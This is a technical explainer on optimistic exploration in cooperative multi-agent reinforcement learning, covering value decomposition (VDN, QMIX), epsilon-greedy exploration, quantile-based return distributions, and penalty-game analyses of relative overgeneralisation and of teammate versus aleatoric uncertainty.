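# Optimistic exploration under aleatoric uncertainty in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

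## Background: how a team of agents learns, explores and estimates returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as a swarm of robots or a squad of units in a computer game, act at the same time and share a single reward. Some of the hardest tasks of this kind have an action that brings a reward only if every agent takes it, and brings a penalty if one agent tries it alone. An agent that judges actions by their average results soon drops such an action. Optimism, which here means acting or learning as if good outcomes were more likely than the average suggests, can keep the agents trying the action long enough to find it together. But when chance affects the results, an optimistic agent can also mistake a lucky result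 for a good action. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in results that chance causes and that more data does not remove.

### The task: a Dec-POMDP

The standard model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it as having a set of agents, a set of states the world can be in, and a set of actions for each agent. The model also specifies the probability that each joint action (one action from every agent) turns one state into another, the reward for each state and joint action, and the probability of each observation the agents might then receive. It has either a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. At every step all agents choose at once, the team gets one reward,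 and each agent sees only its own observation.

One observation may reveal little about the state, so an agent normally acts on its history, the record of its own past actions and observations. A policy assigns an action to each history, and a solution consists of one policy per agent. The number of candidate solutions grows very quickly. With two actions and two possible observations, an agent that acts for three steps can face 7 different observation histories, which allows 2⁷ = 128 policies, so two such agents have 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps, they have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint policies. Exact solution is therefore infeasible for all but tiny problems, and practical methods learn from samples.

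### Returns, action values and the temporal-difference error

The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 to it. The action value Q(h, a) is the average return that follows if the agent takes action a after history h and acts as well as it can from then on. Q-learning, the classic algorithm for estimating these values, starts from arbitrary numbers and corrects them after every step:

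Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, h′ is the new history, the maximum is over the next actions a′, and the learning rate α scales the correction. The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the difference between the new estimate of the return and the old one.

Suppose the current estimate for an action is 2, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The agent takes the action, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a point where its best next action has an estimated value of 5. The new evidence is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, the TD error is 3.5, and the estimate rises to 2 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.35. When the new evidence is below the estimate, the estimate falls at the same rate, so over many visits it settles near the average of what the agent has seen.

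Large problems have too many histories for a table. Deep Q-networks (DQN) replace the table with a neural network and train it to minimize the squared TD error. They draw training examples from a replay buffer of past experience and compute the TD target with an older copy of the network, which makes learning more stable. For partially observable tasks, researchers add a recurrent layer that summarizes the history.

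### Learning alone or training together

The simplest way to train a team is independent Q-learning, in which each agent runs Q-learning on its own history and treats its teammates as part of the environment. As Amato shows, such an agent learns the value of its action averaged over what its teammates did when it took that action. If the teammates never changed, this would be an ordinary single-agent problem. But they are learning too, so each agent's environment keeps changing (non-stationarity), and the proof that Q-learning converges no longer applies.

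Even with correct values, independent learners can fail to coordinate. If two agents must both go left or both go right, the two actions are worth the same to each agent alone, so the agents may choose different directions. Independent learning still works better in practice than these problems suggest. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) calls it a surprisingly strong baseline.

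At the other extreme, a single learner could estimate a value for every joint action. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and choosing actions this way requires pooling what all the agents know at every step. Centralised training with decentralised execution falls between the two extremes. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use every agent's observations and actions and even the true state. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato calls this the most common approach in the field but warns that it does not always beat independent learning.

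### Splitting the team's value: VDN and QMIX

Value decomposition is the main way to do this with action values. The algorithm learns a value for the whole team, Q_tot, but builds it out of one function per agent, so that each agent can take its own piece away when training ends. Value decomposition networks (VDN) use the plainest construction, a sum:

Q_tot(joint history, joint action) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

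Training minimizes the squared TD error of the sum and backpropagates the error through every agent's network. The individual terms need not equal any agent's expected return, because only their sum has to match the team's.

When Q_tot is the sum of the agents' Qᵢ, the agents maximise it together if each picks the action with the highest value under its own Qᵢ. The general requirement that the team's best joint action consist of each agent's own best action is called Individual-Global-Max (IGM). It lets the agents act separately and still maximise Q_tot. It also reduces the computation needed for training, because finding the maximum in the TD error takes a search through 50 individual values in the example above, rather than 100,000 joint ones.

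QMIX, introduced by Rashid and colleagues, keeps IGM but no longer requires Q_tot to be the sum of the agents' values. It requires only that Q_tot be monotonic, so that raising any one agent's value never lowers Q_tot. This is enough to guarantee IGM, because if the agents switch one at a time from any joint action to their individually best actions, no switch can lower Q_tot, and the final joint action is at least as good as the first. A small mixing network, needed only in training, combines the agents' values. Its weights cannot be negative, which guarantees monotonicity, and a second set of networks computes them from the true state.

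Rashid and colleagues built a two-step game to show the benefit of the extra freedom. In the first step, agent 1 chooses between two payoff matrices. In one, every joint action gives a reward of 7. In the other, the reward is 8 if both agents play B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The agents explored completely at random for 5,000 episodes, so both methods saw every outcome. The table gives the values they learned for the second matrix, next to the closest fit a sum can achieve when all four joint actions are weighted equally.

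| Joint action | True payoff | Closest possible sum | VDN learned | QMIX learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 0 | −1.5 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| (A, B) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| (B, A) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| (B, B) | 8 | 6.5 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

VDN ranks the four joint actions sensibly but estimates the value of the best one at about 6.5. That is less than the safe payoff of 7, so agent 1 picks the wrong table and the team earns 7, whereas QMIX earns 8. More data would not have helped VDN, because no sum of per-agent values can reproduce those payoffs.

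QMIX cannot exactly represent payoffs where an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment, because no monotonic function can. The problem does not arise in this game, where B is the better action for each agent whatever the other does. It does arise in tasks that punish an agent for trying the right action alone.

### ε-greedy exploration

Agents that always take the action with the highest estimated value may never discover a better one. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes its highest-valued action, and with probability ε it draws an action at random from all those available, the highest-valued one included. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the resulting probabilities, for a set of |A| actions, as

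- 1 − ε + ε/|A| for the highest-valued action,
- ε/|A| for each of the others.

With ten actions and ε = 0.05 this gives 95.5% and 0.5%.

Researchers normally start with a high ε and lower it, which they call annealing. On the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a benchmark of small battles in the game StarCraft II, Rashid and colleagues lowered ε linearly from 1.0 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 time steps and then held it there. They turned exploration off for test games.

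Each agent in a team draws its random actions separately, so the chance that at least one of n agents is exploring at a given step is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, as Lyu and Amato (2020) point out in *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. At the final ε of 0.05, that chance is 23% for a team of five and 75% for a team of 27, the largest in SMAC. An agent therefore learns from experience that includes many random moves by its teammates, which biases its estimate of the value of any action that needs their cooperation.

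ε-greedy is also indiscriminate. It gives an action the agent has tried twice the same extra probability as one it has tried ten thousand times. A single agent follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty when it values a little-tried action near the top of the range that the evidence still allows, and so tries it. If the action is good the agent has found something, and if it is bad the estimate falls and the agent stops.

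### Return distributions and quantiles

An action value is an average, so actions with very different distributions of returns can have the same value. For example, an action that returns −10 with probability 0.2, 0 with probability 0.5 and +20 with probability 0.3 has a value of −2 + 0 + 6 = 4, the same as an action that always returns 4. Distributional reinforcement learning models the whole distribution of returns and treats Q as its mean.

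The quantile function is a convenient way to represent such a distribution. It takes a quantile level τ between 0 and 1 and gives the smallest return that at least a share τ of all returns do not exceed. For a smooth distribution, the quantile at 0.9 is the return that the agent exceeds a tenth of the time. In the three-outcome example, the quantile function is a step function that equals −10 for levels up to 0.2, 0 from there up to 0.7, and 20 above that. The median (level 0.5) is thus 0, and the quantile at 0.9 is 20. Averaging the function over all levels gives 0.2 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 20 = 4, which is again the ordinary action value. The distribution describes the randomness of the returns, not how unsure the agent is of its own estimates, and this distinction is important for exploration.

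Quantile regression learns a quantile from one sampled return at a time by penalising errors unequally. The penalty per unit of error is τ when the estimate is too low and 1 − τ when it is too high. (The formula in the paper that introduced QR-DQN, discussed below, uses these weights, but the sentence that leads into it swaps them.) If the sampled return is at or above the estimate, the estimate rises by α × τ; otherwise it falls by α × (1 − τ). Suppose τ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and the estimate starts at 10. Three returns in ten are +20 and raise the estimate by 0.09 each, while the other seven lower it by 0.01 each, an average gain of 0.02 per sample. The estimate climbs until it hovers around 20. At τ = 0.5 the steps are 0.05 in both directions, so the seven lower returns outweigh the three higher ones and the estimate falls to 0. Both values match the staircase.

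In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) turned this into a deep learning algorithm, QR-DQN. It outputs N numbers per action instead of DQN's one, each estimating the quantile of the return at a fixed level. The main experiments used N = 200, with levels 0.0025, 0.0075 and so on up to 0.9975. To get sampled returns, the algorithm adds the reward to the discounted value of each of the next action's quantiles, then compares each sample with every current estimate. It still chooses actions by the mean of their N estimates. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 211% of a human player's, compared with 79% for DQN.

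The implicit quantile network (IQN) replaces the fixed levels with a level τ that the network takes as an extra input. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, draw τ at random between 0 and 1 during training, and the network estimates the return at that level. To choose an action, the agent draws 32 levels, averages the 32 estimates for each action and takes the action with the highest average. Because the network accepts any level, the agent can also average over only part of the range, such as the top quarter, and so prefer actions with a large upside. Later work mostly refines the quantile function itself. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) describes variants that prevent the curves from crossing, which happens in the basic method when, for example, the estimate for level 0.6 falls below the estimate for level 0.5.

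Several papers, including *DFAC Framework* (2021), combine quantile functions with value decomposition. In *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2023) observed that these team methods long continued to use ε-greedy exploration. The agents learned whole distributions of returns but did not use them to explore.

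## Why the best joint action looks bad to each agent alone

### The penalty game

In a one-shot game, two agents simultaneously choose one of three actions each, a1, a2 or a3. The team earns 8 if both choose a1, loses 12 if only one does, and earns nothing otherwise. Son and colleagues introduced this penalty game in their paper on QTRAN, an alternative to QMIX, and later papers on value decomposition have also used the game.

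| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| a2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| a3 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Once both agents play a1, neither has a reason to change its action. The same holds for the four outcomes worth 0, because an agent that switches to a1 while its teammate plays a2 or a3 lowers the team's reward from 0 to -12. All five joint actions are Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent can improve the result by changing only its own action. The team can move from an equilibrium worth 0 to the best one only if both agents switch to a1 together.

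An agent that learns alone sees only the average payoff of each of its own actions. Against a teammate that plays all three actions equally often, the averages are

- a1: (8 − 12 − 12) / 3 = −5.33
- a2 or a3: (−12 + 0 + 0) / 3 = −4

So a1 is the worst choice against that teammate. More generally, if the teammate plays a1 with probability p, then a1 averages 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12 and a2 averages −12p. a1 is better than a2 only when p is above 3/8.

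ε-greedy exploration cannot supply that 3/8. If the teammate's highest-valued action is a2 or a3, it plays a1 only when a random draw happens to land there, which has probability ε/3. That is at most 1/3, even at ε = 1, when every move is random. Lowering ε makes things worse:

| Teammate's highest-valued action | ε | Chance that it plays a1 | Average for a1 | Average for a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
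| any | 1 | 1/3 | −5.33 | −4.00 |
| a2 | 0.5 | 1/6 | −8.67 | −2.00 |
| a2 | 0.05 | 1/60 | −11.67 | −0.20 |
| a1 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 1.33 | −8.00 |
| a1 | 0.05 | 29/30 | 7.33 | −11.60 |

The last two rows show that the agents would keep the good outcome if they reached it. A teammate that ranks a1 first plays it with probability 1 − 2ε/3, which is above 3/8 for any ε below 15/16. But the usual schedule starts at ε = 1, and by the time ε has fallen below 15/16, both agents have normally learned to rank a1 last. The gap at ε = 1 is only 1.33 points, while single payoffs for a1 vary between 8 and −12, so a few lucky draws sometimes leave a1 ranked first at that point.

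With a top payoff of w and a penalty of c, a1 is the better choice when p exceeds a threshold of c / (w + 2c). Cutting w from 8 to 4 raises the threshold to 3/7. Raising w to 12 lowers it to 1/3, so all three actions have the same expected payoff against a random teammate. The threshold stays below 1/2 however large the penalty is, because an agent that avoids a1 also gets the penalty whenever its teammate plays it.

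### Relative overgeneralisation

This pull towards a safe, inferior joint action is called relative overgeneralisation. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the case where an inferior Nash equilibrium gives a higher average reward than the best one when each agent's action is paired with an arbitrary action from the other agent.

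The definition assumes agents that rate an action by its average payoff. An agent that rated each action by the best payoff it had seen would solve the penalty game quickly, since 8 is greater than 0. It would choose the wrong action in the coin version, where a fair flip between +12 and −12 replaces the 0 for (a3, a3).

The problem is older than deep learning. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied how a game's structure and the agents' exploration affect whether simple Q-learners settle on the best equilibrium or a worse one. The Climb Game, which Palmer and colleagues trace back to Claus and Boutilier, shows a slower version of the same failure.

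| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a random teammate, agent 1 averages −6.33 for A, −5.67 for B and 1.67 for C, while agent 2 averages −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so both start with C. Once agent 2 mostly plays C, agent 1 does better with B (6 rather than 5), and then agent 2 does better with B as well (7 rather than 6). They stay there, earning 7 instead of the 11 they would get if both played A, because the team would get −30 if only one of them switched to A.

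*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) identifies five difficulties for agents that learn separately: choosing the best of several equilibria, non-stationarity, stochasticity, exploration by teammates, and shadowed equilibria. Shadowing is related to the comparison of averages but is a stricter condition. A joint policy shadows an equilibrium if the worst return when one agent deviates from the equilibrium is lower than the worst return when one agent deviates from that policy. In the Climb Game, (C, C) shadows (A, A) because a single agent's deviation from (A, A) can return −30, while one from (C, C) never returns less than 0. The penalty game is a borderline case. The worst such deviation returns −12 from both (a1, a1) and (a2, a2), so (a2, a2) does not strictly shadow the best outcome, and the agents choose badly because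 they compare averages.

*Negotiated Reasoning* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to what each agent assumes about the others. In one task, two particles must reach a landmark at the same time, and two agents steer each particle, one horizontally and one vertically. Agents that explore at random keep bringing in one particle without the other, are penalized, and learn to avoid the landmark. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, agents avoid this problem if each one models its teammates as playing their part in the best joint policy during training, and if its model matches their behavior during execution. In the penalty game, the training assumption amounts to setting p to 1 instead of estimating it from experience, which makes a1 worth 8 and a2 worth −12.

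It also helps if the agents can see each other. Palmer and colleagues built the Climb Game into a grid world where two firefighters must each make an irreversible choice. Agents that gave less weight to bad outcomes did well when they could watch each other choose, but settled on inferior joint policies when they could not.

### Exploring teammates

Even teammates that have learned the right action do not always play it, because they are still exploring. The survey by Matignon and colleagues calls this the alter-exploration problem. It grows quickly with the size of the team, as the chance that at least one of n agents is exploring, 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, shows:

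| ε | 2 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.8% | 22.6% | 40.1% |
| 0.1 | 19.0% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| 0.5 | 75.0% | 96.9% | 99.9% |

These figures overstate the disruption, because a random draw can still pick the highest-valued action. With three actions and ε = 0.05, at least one of ten agents departs from its highest-valued action on about 29% of steps, not 40%.

Exploration by other agents can lower the estimated value of the best joint action. In a penalty game with ten agents and three actions each, suppose the reward is 8 if all agents play a1 and −12 if only some do. Even if all ten already ranked a1 first, they would average −1.97 at ε = 0.1, because exploration would often make at least one of them choose another action. The best joint action is also harder to find with more agents. Two agents playing at random choose it once in 9 tries on average, and ten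 agents once in 59,049. Lyu and Amato describe alter-exploration as amplifying the problem of shadowed equilibria.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested how value decomposition performs as teams grow. They generated random one-step games in which only a few joint actions have positive payoffs and a single agent deviating from one of them causes a large loss. With three agents and five actions, 5 of the 125 joint actions have positive payoffs, and QMIX found only the smallest of these payoffs. With five agents, 5 of 3,125 do, and the existing methods they tried rarely earned a positive payoff.

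### How exploration weights the loss

Value decomposition trains with every agent's action in view, so one might expect it to escape the trap. The learner can tell that a −12 came from a mismatched pair. Zhang and colleagues explain why it fails anyway, starting from the loss that the networks minimise over a batch B of samples from the replay buffer:

loss = (1/|B|) × Σ over the batch of [Q_tot(a) − y]²

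Here a is the joint action in a sample and y is its TD target. The same joint actions turn up again and again. If the agents choose a with probability π(a), it appears about |B| × π(a) times in the batch, so adding up the repeats gives

loss ≈ Σ over joint actions of π(a) × [Q_tot(a) − y(a)]²

Nobody chose these weights, which come from the agents' own exploration. (The step assumes that the buffer reflects how the agents currently behave, which Zhang and colleagues justify by its small size relative to the whole of training.) Since the agents explore independently, π(a) is the product of their individual probabilities. Written from the point of view of agent i, the loss becomes

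loss ≈ Σ over aᵢ of π(aᵢ) × Σ over teammates' actions of π(teammates' actions) × [Q_tot(a) − y(a)]²

The inner sum averages the errors for agent i's action over the actions its teammates happened to take, just as the independent learner averaged its payoffs.

The weights are very uneven when ε is low. In Tao and colleagues' formulation of ε-greedy exploration, a joint action in which m of the n agents take their highest-valued action has probability (1 − ε + ε/|A|)ᵐ × (ε/|A|)ⁿ⁻ᵐ. In the penalty game with ε = 0.05, if both agents rank a2 first, (a2, a2) has 93.4% of the weight and (a1, a1) has 0.028%. Outcomes in which only one agent plays a1 together have 3.3%, so a1 fails 118 times for every success on average.

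When the agents explore independently, VDN's best-fitting sum gives each action a value equal to its average payoff against the teammate, plus a constant. VDN therefore ranks a1 first only if the agents play it with probability above 3/8, the same threshold as for an independent learner.

Zhang and colleagues trained QMIX and VDN on the penalty game with ε held at 1, so that all nine joint actions had equal weight. QMIX estimated the value of (a1, a1), whose true value is 8, at −7.76. It gave the same estimate to each of the four penalised outcomes and about 0 to the rest. The average of one 8 and four −12s is −8, so QMIX had in effect merged the five outcomes that involve a1. VDN put (a1, a1) at −3.48, the lowest of its nine estimates, and (a3, a3) at −2.56, the highest. VDN had not reached the best additive fit, which would put (a1, a1) at −6.22, but its estimates already had the same ranking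 as that fit. Teams that follow either method's estimates avoid a1 and earn 0.

### Is the network or the sampling to blame?

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, attribute the failure to QMIX's restriction to monotonic functions, combined with a loss that weights every joint action equally. To rule out exploration as a cause, they considered an idealised QMIX that knows the true payoff of every joint action and picks the monotonic function with the smallest squared error. They report that, in the penalty game, this function assigns −12 to all five outcomes that involve a1 and 0 to the others. Because this ranks a1 last, they conclude that the failure does not depend on exploration.

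But that fit has a squared error of 20² = 400, all of it from (a1, a1), and other monotonic functions fit better. Raising the five entries from −12 to −8 cuts the error to 320. A function with 8 for (a1, a1) and −6 for everything else is also monotonic, has an error of only 288, and ranks a1 first. So with equal weights, the best monotonic fit to this game has its maximum at the right joint action.

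The same problem occurs in other games. If the top payoff is 4 instead of 8, the fit that ranks a1 last has an error of 204.8, while the best fit that ranks a1 first has an error of 288. In *MAVEN*, Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) trained QMIX with equal visits to every joint action on a payoff table with a best entry of 10.4, two zeros for one kind of mismatch, and 10 everywhere else. QMIX valued the best entry at 6.08 and chose an outcome worth 10.

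In the penalty game, Zhang and colleagues observed −7.76, close to the −8 of the fit with an error of 320, so training had stopped at a suboptimal solution. This is probably because a1 has the lowest average at the start, so each agent's own value for a1 drops first. Once it has dropped, a monotonic network cannot assign (a1, a1) a higher value than its neighbours.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to sampling. They kept the QMIX network but changed exploration so that agents more often tried actions whose best results had been high. QMIX then estimated (a1, a1) at 7.8 and every other joint action between −6.1 and −6.4, close to the solution with 8 and −6. VDN, which is more restricted because it can only represent sums, also reached 7.8. A monotonic network can therefore identify the best joint action in this game, although its estimates for the inferior ones are badly wrong.

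The weights derived above show how much sampling affects the fit. With ε = 0.05 again, if both agents rank a2 first, a monotonic fit that ranks a1 last has a weighted squared error of 0.11, while the best one that ranks a1 first has an error of 4.57. If both agents rank a1 first, the weights shift, and the errors become 24.2 and 0.16, respectively. The network, payoffs and ε are the same in both cases, but each ranking produces data that support it.

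Tao and colleagues turn this into a general theory. They call a joint action a stable point if, starting with it as their highest-valued choice, the agents still choose it after training to convergence with the weights and other terms that this choice implies. Training can end at any stable point, depending on where it starts. They find stable points that are not optimal even in QPLEX, a method that can represent every payoff table compatible with IGM. They think earlier analyses missed this because those analyses examined only whether a method stays at the best joint action once it is there.

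More random exploration is not a reliable way out. Mahajan and colleagues analyse QMIX under ε-greedy exploration with a fixed number of training steps, in games like their table above. They derive a minimum probability that QMIX learns an inferior action, and this minimum rises with ε. (A rising minimum does not strictly prove that the probability itself rises, though they read it that way.)

*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) kept ordinary ε-greedy exploration and instead removed the monotonicity constraint from the network. In its version of the penalty game, the best joint action has a payoff of 12. The unconstrained network learned all nine payoffs correctly, and each agent ranked its part of the best joint action first. In the same experiment, standard QMIX estimated the value of the best joint action at −12.0.

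However, Hu and colleagues note that both versions of the network fail when the agents play uniformly at random. An unconstrained network can then match every payoff even though the agents' individually preferred actions do not form the best joint action, and the loss does not penalise the mismatch. Hu and colleagues also give a proof that under nearly greedy play these mismatched solutions are unstable saddle points, so training moves away from them. The proof cannot be right as written. The loss is a weighted sum of squares, so it is never negative, and it is zero at any solution that matches every payoff, which makes such a solution a minimum rather than a saddle point.

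| Mixing network | Uniformly random play | ε-greedy | Play skewed towards high returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic (QMIX) | Zhang and colleagues: −7.76 for a payoff of 8 | Hu and colleagues: −12.0 for a payoff of 12 | Zhang and colleagues: 7.8 for a payoff of 8 |
| Unconstrained | Hu and colleagues: fails | Hu and colleagues: 12.0 for a payoff of 12 | – |

Changing either the network or the sampling was enough to solve the game, so neither is the whole cause. The monotonic network can rank a1 last with little loss, and the sampling determines whether training settles on that ranking. The evidence for the network's role is somewhat weaker than the table suggests, because a payoff of 12 puts the threshold at exactly 1/3, where a1 looks no worse than the other actions to an agent whose teammate acts randomly. With a payoff of 8, a1 does look worse.

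Agents that sample differently can keep the monotonic network, which guarantees that their separate choices maximise Q_tot. Removing the monotonic constraint loses that guarantee until training has converged, so the maximum in the TD target is no longer reliable. Hu and colleagues therefore replaced it with the value of the joint action that the agents took next.

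## Chance, teammates and missing data: three reasons why returns vary

An agent that keeps playing a1 in the penalty game gets 8 on some tries and −12 on others. The rewards look random to the agent, but each joint action always gives the same reward, so all the variation comes from the teammate's choice of action. In other games, some of the variation comes from chance, and an agent with little experience is also unsure of its own estimates. Whether optimism helps depends on which of these three sources of uncertainty the agent faces.

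### Two tests for three kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Suppose an agent has tried a1 twice and lost 12 both times, which happens with probability 4/9 if its teammate plays all three actions equally often. The agent cannot yet tell whether a1 always loses. Against this teammate, the returns of a1 have a standard deviation of 9.43. The average of n tries is therefore typically off by 9.43/√n, which is 6.7 after two tries, 0.94 after 100 and 0.09 after 10,000.

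Teammate uncertainty is the spread in one agent's returns caused by its teammates' behaviour. After 10,000 tries the agent knows the average return of a1 almost exactly, but the next return is still either 8 or −12. The spread disappears if the teammate settles on one action, because a1 then always returns 8 (if the teammate plays a1) or always −12 (if the teammate plays a2 or a3).

Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in returns that chance causes. If a joint action gives a reward of +12 or −12 depending on a coin flip, neither more data nor a predictable teammate makes the next reward easier to predict.

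| Kind of uncertainty | Example | Does it vanish with more data? | Does it vanish if teammates always take the same action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Two tries of a1, both −12 | Yes | No |
| Teammate | a1 pays 8 or −12, depending on the teammate | No | Yes |
| Aleatoric | A coin flip between +12 and −12 | No | No |

Removing the spread in returns that teammates cause requires fixing their actions, not just their policies, because a teammate with a fixed policy, such as ε-greedy with a constant ε, still chooses some actions at random. More data help only if they reflect the teammates' current behavior, so old returns become outdated as the teammates learn.

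### The coin version of the penalty game

Replacing the 0 for (a3, a3) in the penalty game with a fair coin flip between +12 and −12 illustrates all of this in one example.

| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| a2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| a3 | −12 | 0 | +12 or −12 |

The coin is worth 0 on average, so every joint action keeps its average payoff from the original game, and (a1, a1) is still the best. But the highest payoff anyone sees is now 12, from (a3, a3).

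Matignon and colleagues credit Kapetanakis and Kudenko with a variant of the Climb Game in which (B, B) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a certain 7. Palmer and colleagues point out that agents that rate each action by the highest reward they have seen are drawn to B, because 14 is more than the 11 that (A, A) always gives.

Against a teammate that plays all three actions equally often, the returns in the coin version are as follows.

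| Action | Possible returns (probability) | Mean | Variance due to the teammate | Variance due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | −12 (2/3), 8 (1/3) | −5.33 | 88.9 | 0 |
| a2 | −12 (1/3), 0 (2/3) | −4 | 32 | 0 |
| a3 | −12 (1/2), 0 (1/3), 12 (1/6) | −4 | 32 | 48 |

For a3, the return is −12 with probability 1/2, because the teammate plays a1 a third of the time, and it plays a3 and the coin lands badly a sixth of the time. The variance also has two parts. The average payoffs of a3 against the teammate's three actions are −12, 0 and 0, which have a variance of 32. The coin has a variance of 144 but is flipped only a third of the time, so it adds 48.

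As quantile functions, the same distributions are staircases:

- a1 returns −12 at levels up to 2/3, and 8 above that.
- a2 returns −12 at levels up to 1/3, and 0 above that.
- a3 returns −12 at levels up to 1/2, 0 from there up to 5/6, and 12 above that.

At level 0.9 the three values are 8, 0 and 12, so a3 looks best.

The highest possible return is 8 for a1 and 12 for a3, but the agents can get 8 every time by both playing a1. The return from a3 depends on a coin flip, so whatever the agents do, they gain 12 half the time and lose 12 the other half. Optimism about a1 can therefore prove correct if the teammate also plays a1, while the outcome of a3 is left to chance.

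### Bad luck or a teammate's exploration?

An independent learner sees only its own action and the reward. If it plays a3 and loses 12, either its teammate played a1 or the coin landed badly. If the teammate plays at random, its choice of a1 causes two thirds of these losses. If the teammate ranks a3 first and explores with ε = 0.05, the coin causes 97% of them. In both cases the agent loses 12 half the time it plays a3, so it cannot tell from the frequency of the loss which teammate it has.

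A stronger version of the argument uses a slot machine with three levers instead of a coin. Lever a1 pays 8 with probability 1/3 and −12 otherwise, while a2 and a3 pay 0 with probability 2/3 and −12 otherwise. For each action, an agent pulling these levers sees the same distribution of rewards as one playing the original penalty game with a random teammate. Any learning rule that uses only the agent's own actions and rewards will therefore behave the same way in both. On the slot machine, it should drop a1, which earns 1.33 less per try on average than a2. In the penalty game, dropping a1 means that the team never earns 8, so no such rule can be right in both cases.

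This holds only while the teammate's behaviour stays the same. If the teammate starts to play a1 more often, the share of 8s rises, which would not happen on a slot machine with fixed odds. But the rise is only weak evidence that a teammate is causing the variation, because an environment can change too, and a teammate that explores at a constant rate produces no such change. Matignon and colleagues note that the agent does not know whether a teammate changed its policy, a teammate explored, or the game is random. Lyu and Amato describe chance and shifts in teammates' policies as traditionally indistinguishable, and *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (2023) traces the point back to Claus and Boutilier.

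A learner that records the joint action does not have this problem. Its record for (a1, a1) contains only 8s, and its record for (a3, a3) contains both +12s and −12s. The ambiguity comes back when value decomposition gives each agent a function of its own action alone. Methods that try to separate the sources therefore need extra information or assumptions. For example, *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives an optimistic update for agents that learn separately, but only for environments in which the next state does not depend on chance.

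### What an agent can infer if it sees more

*Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013; first published in 1996) studies agents that see a little more than their reward. Two agents each try to move left or right, and they earn 1 if they end up in the same place and 0 otherwise. Each move fails with probability 0.1 and takes the agent to the opposite side. The agents therefore meet 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) if they aim for the same side, and 18% of the time if they aim for different sides. Both agents know these probabilities and see where everyone ends up, but neither sees which side the other aimed for.

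Each agent uses Bayes' rule to estimate from the outcome which action its partner chose. It keeps a count for each action its partner could take, and both counts start at 1. If B ends up on the right, A considers it 90% likely that B aimed right, so it adds 0.9 to the count for right and 0.1 to the count for left. A then aims for the side it expects B to choose.

Suppose A aims left, B aims right, and both moves succeed. A now expects B to go right and B expects A to go left, so both switch sides and miss each other again. Boutilier found that only a failed move can break this cycle. In simulations with failure probabilities from 0.01 to 0.2, agents with more reliable moves took longer to coordinate. With perfectly reliable moves the difficulty goes away, because the counts are tied again after two rounds. The agents then choose at random and have an even chance of matching.

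A run of bad luck may also make agents stop coordinating after they have learned to. Boutilier's remedy was to let agents form conventions. After each outcome, they compare how likely each of the best joint actions was to produce it, and permanently discard any that was less likely than another. For example, both agents end up on the left with probability 0.81 if both aimed left and 0.01 if both aimed right. When they see this outcome, they discard "both right", even if both had aimed right and failed. Because they see the same outcome and know the same probabilities, they always discard the same options.

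An ordinary Q-learner lacks what this relies on, because it does not know the probabilities and its reward may reveal little about what its partner did. Boutilier himself warns that agents learn very little from a failure if they see only that they reached a bad state.

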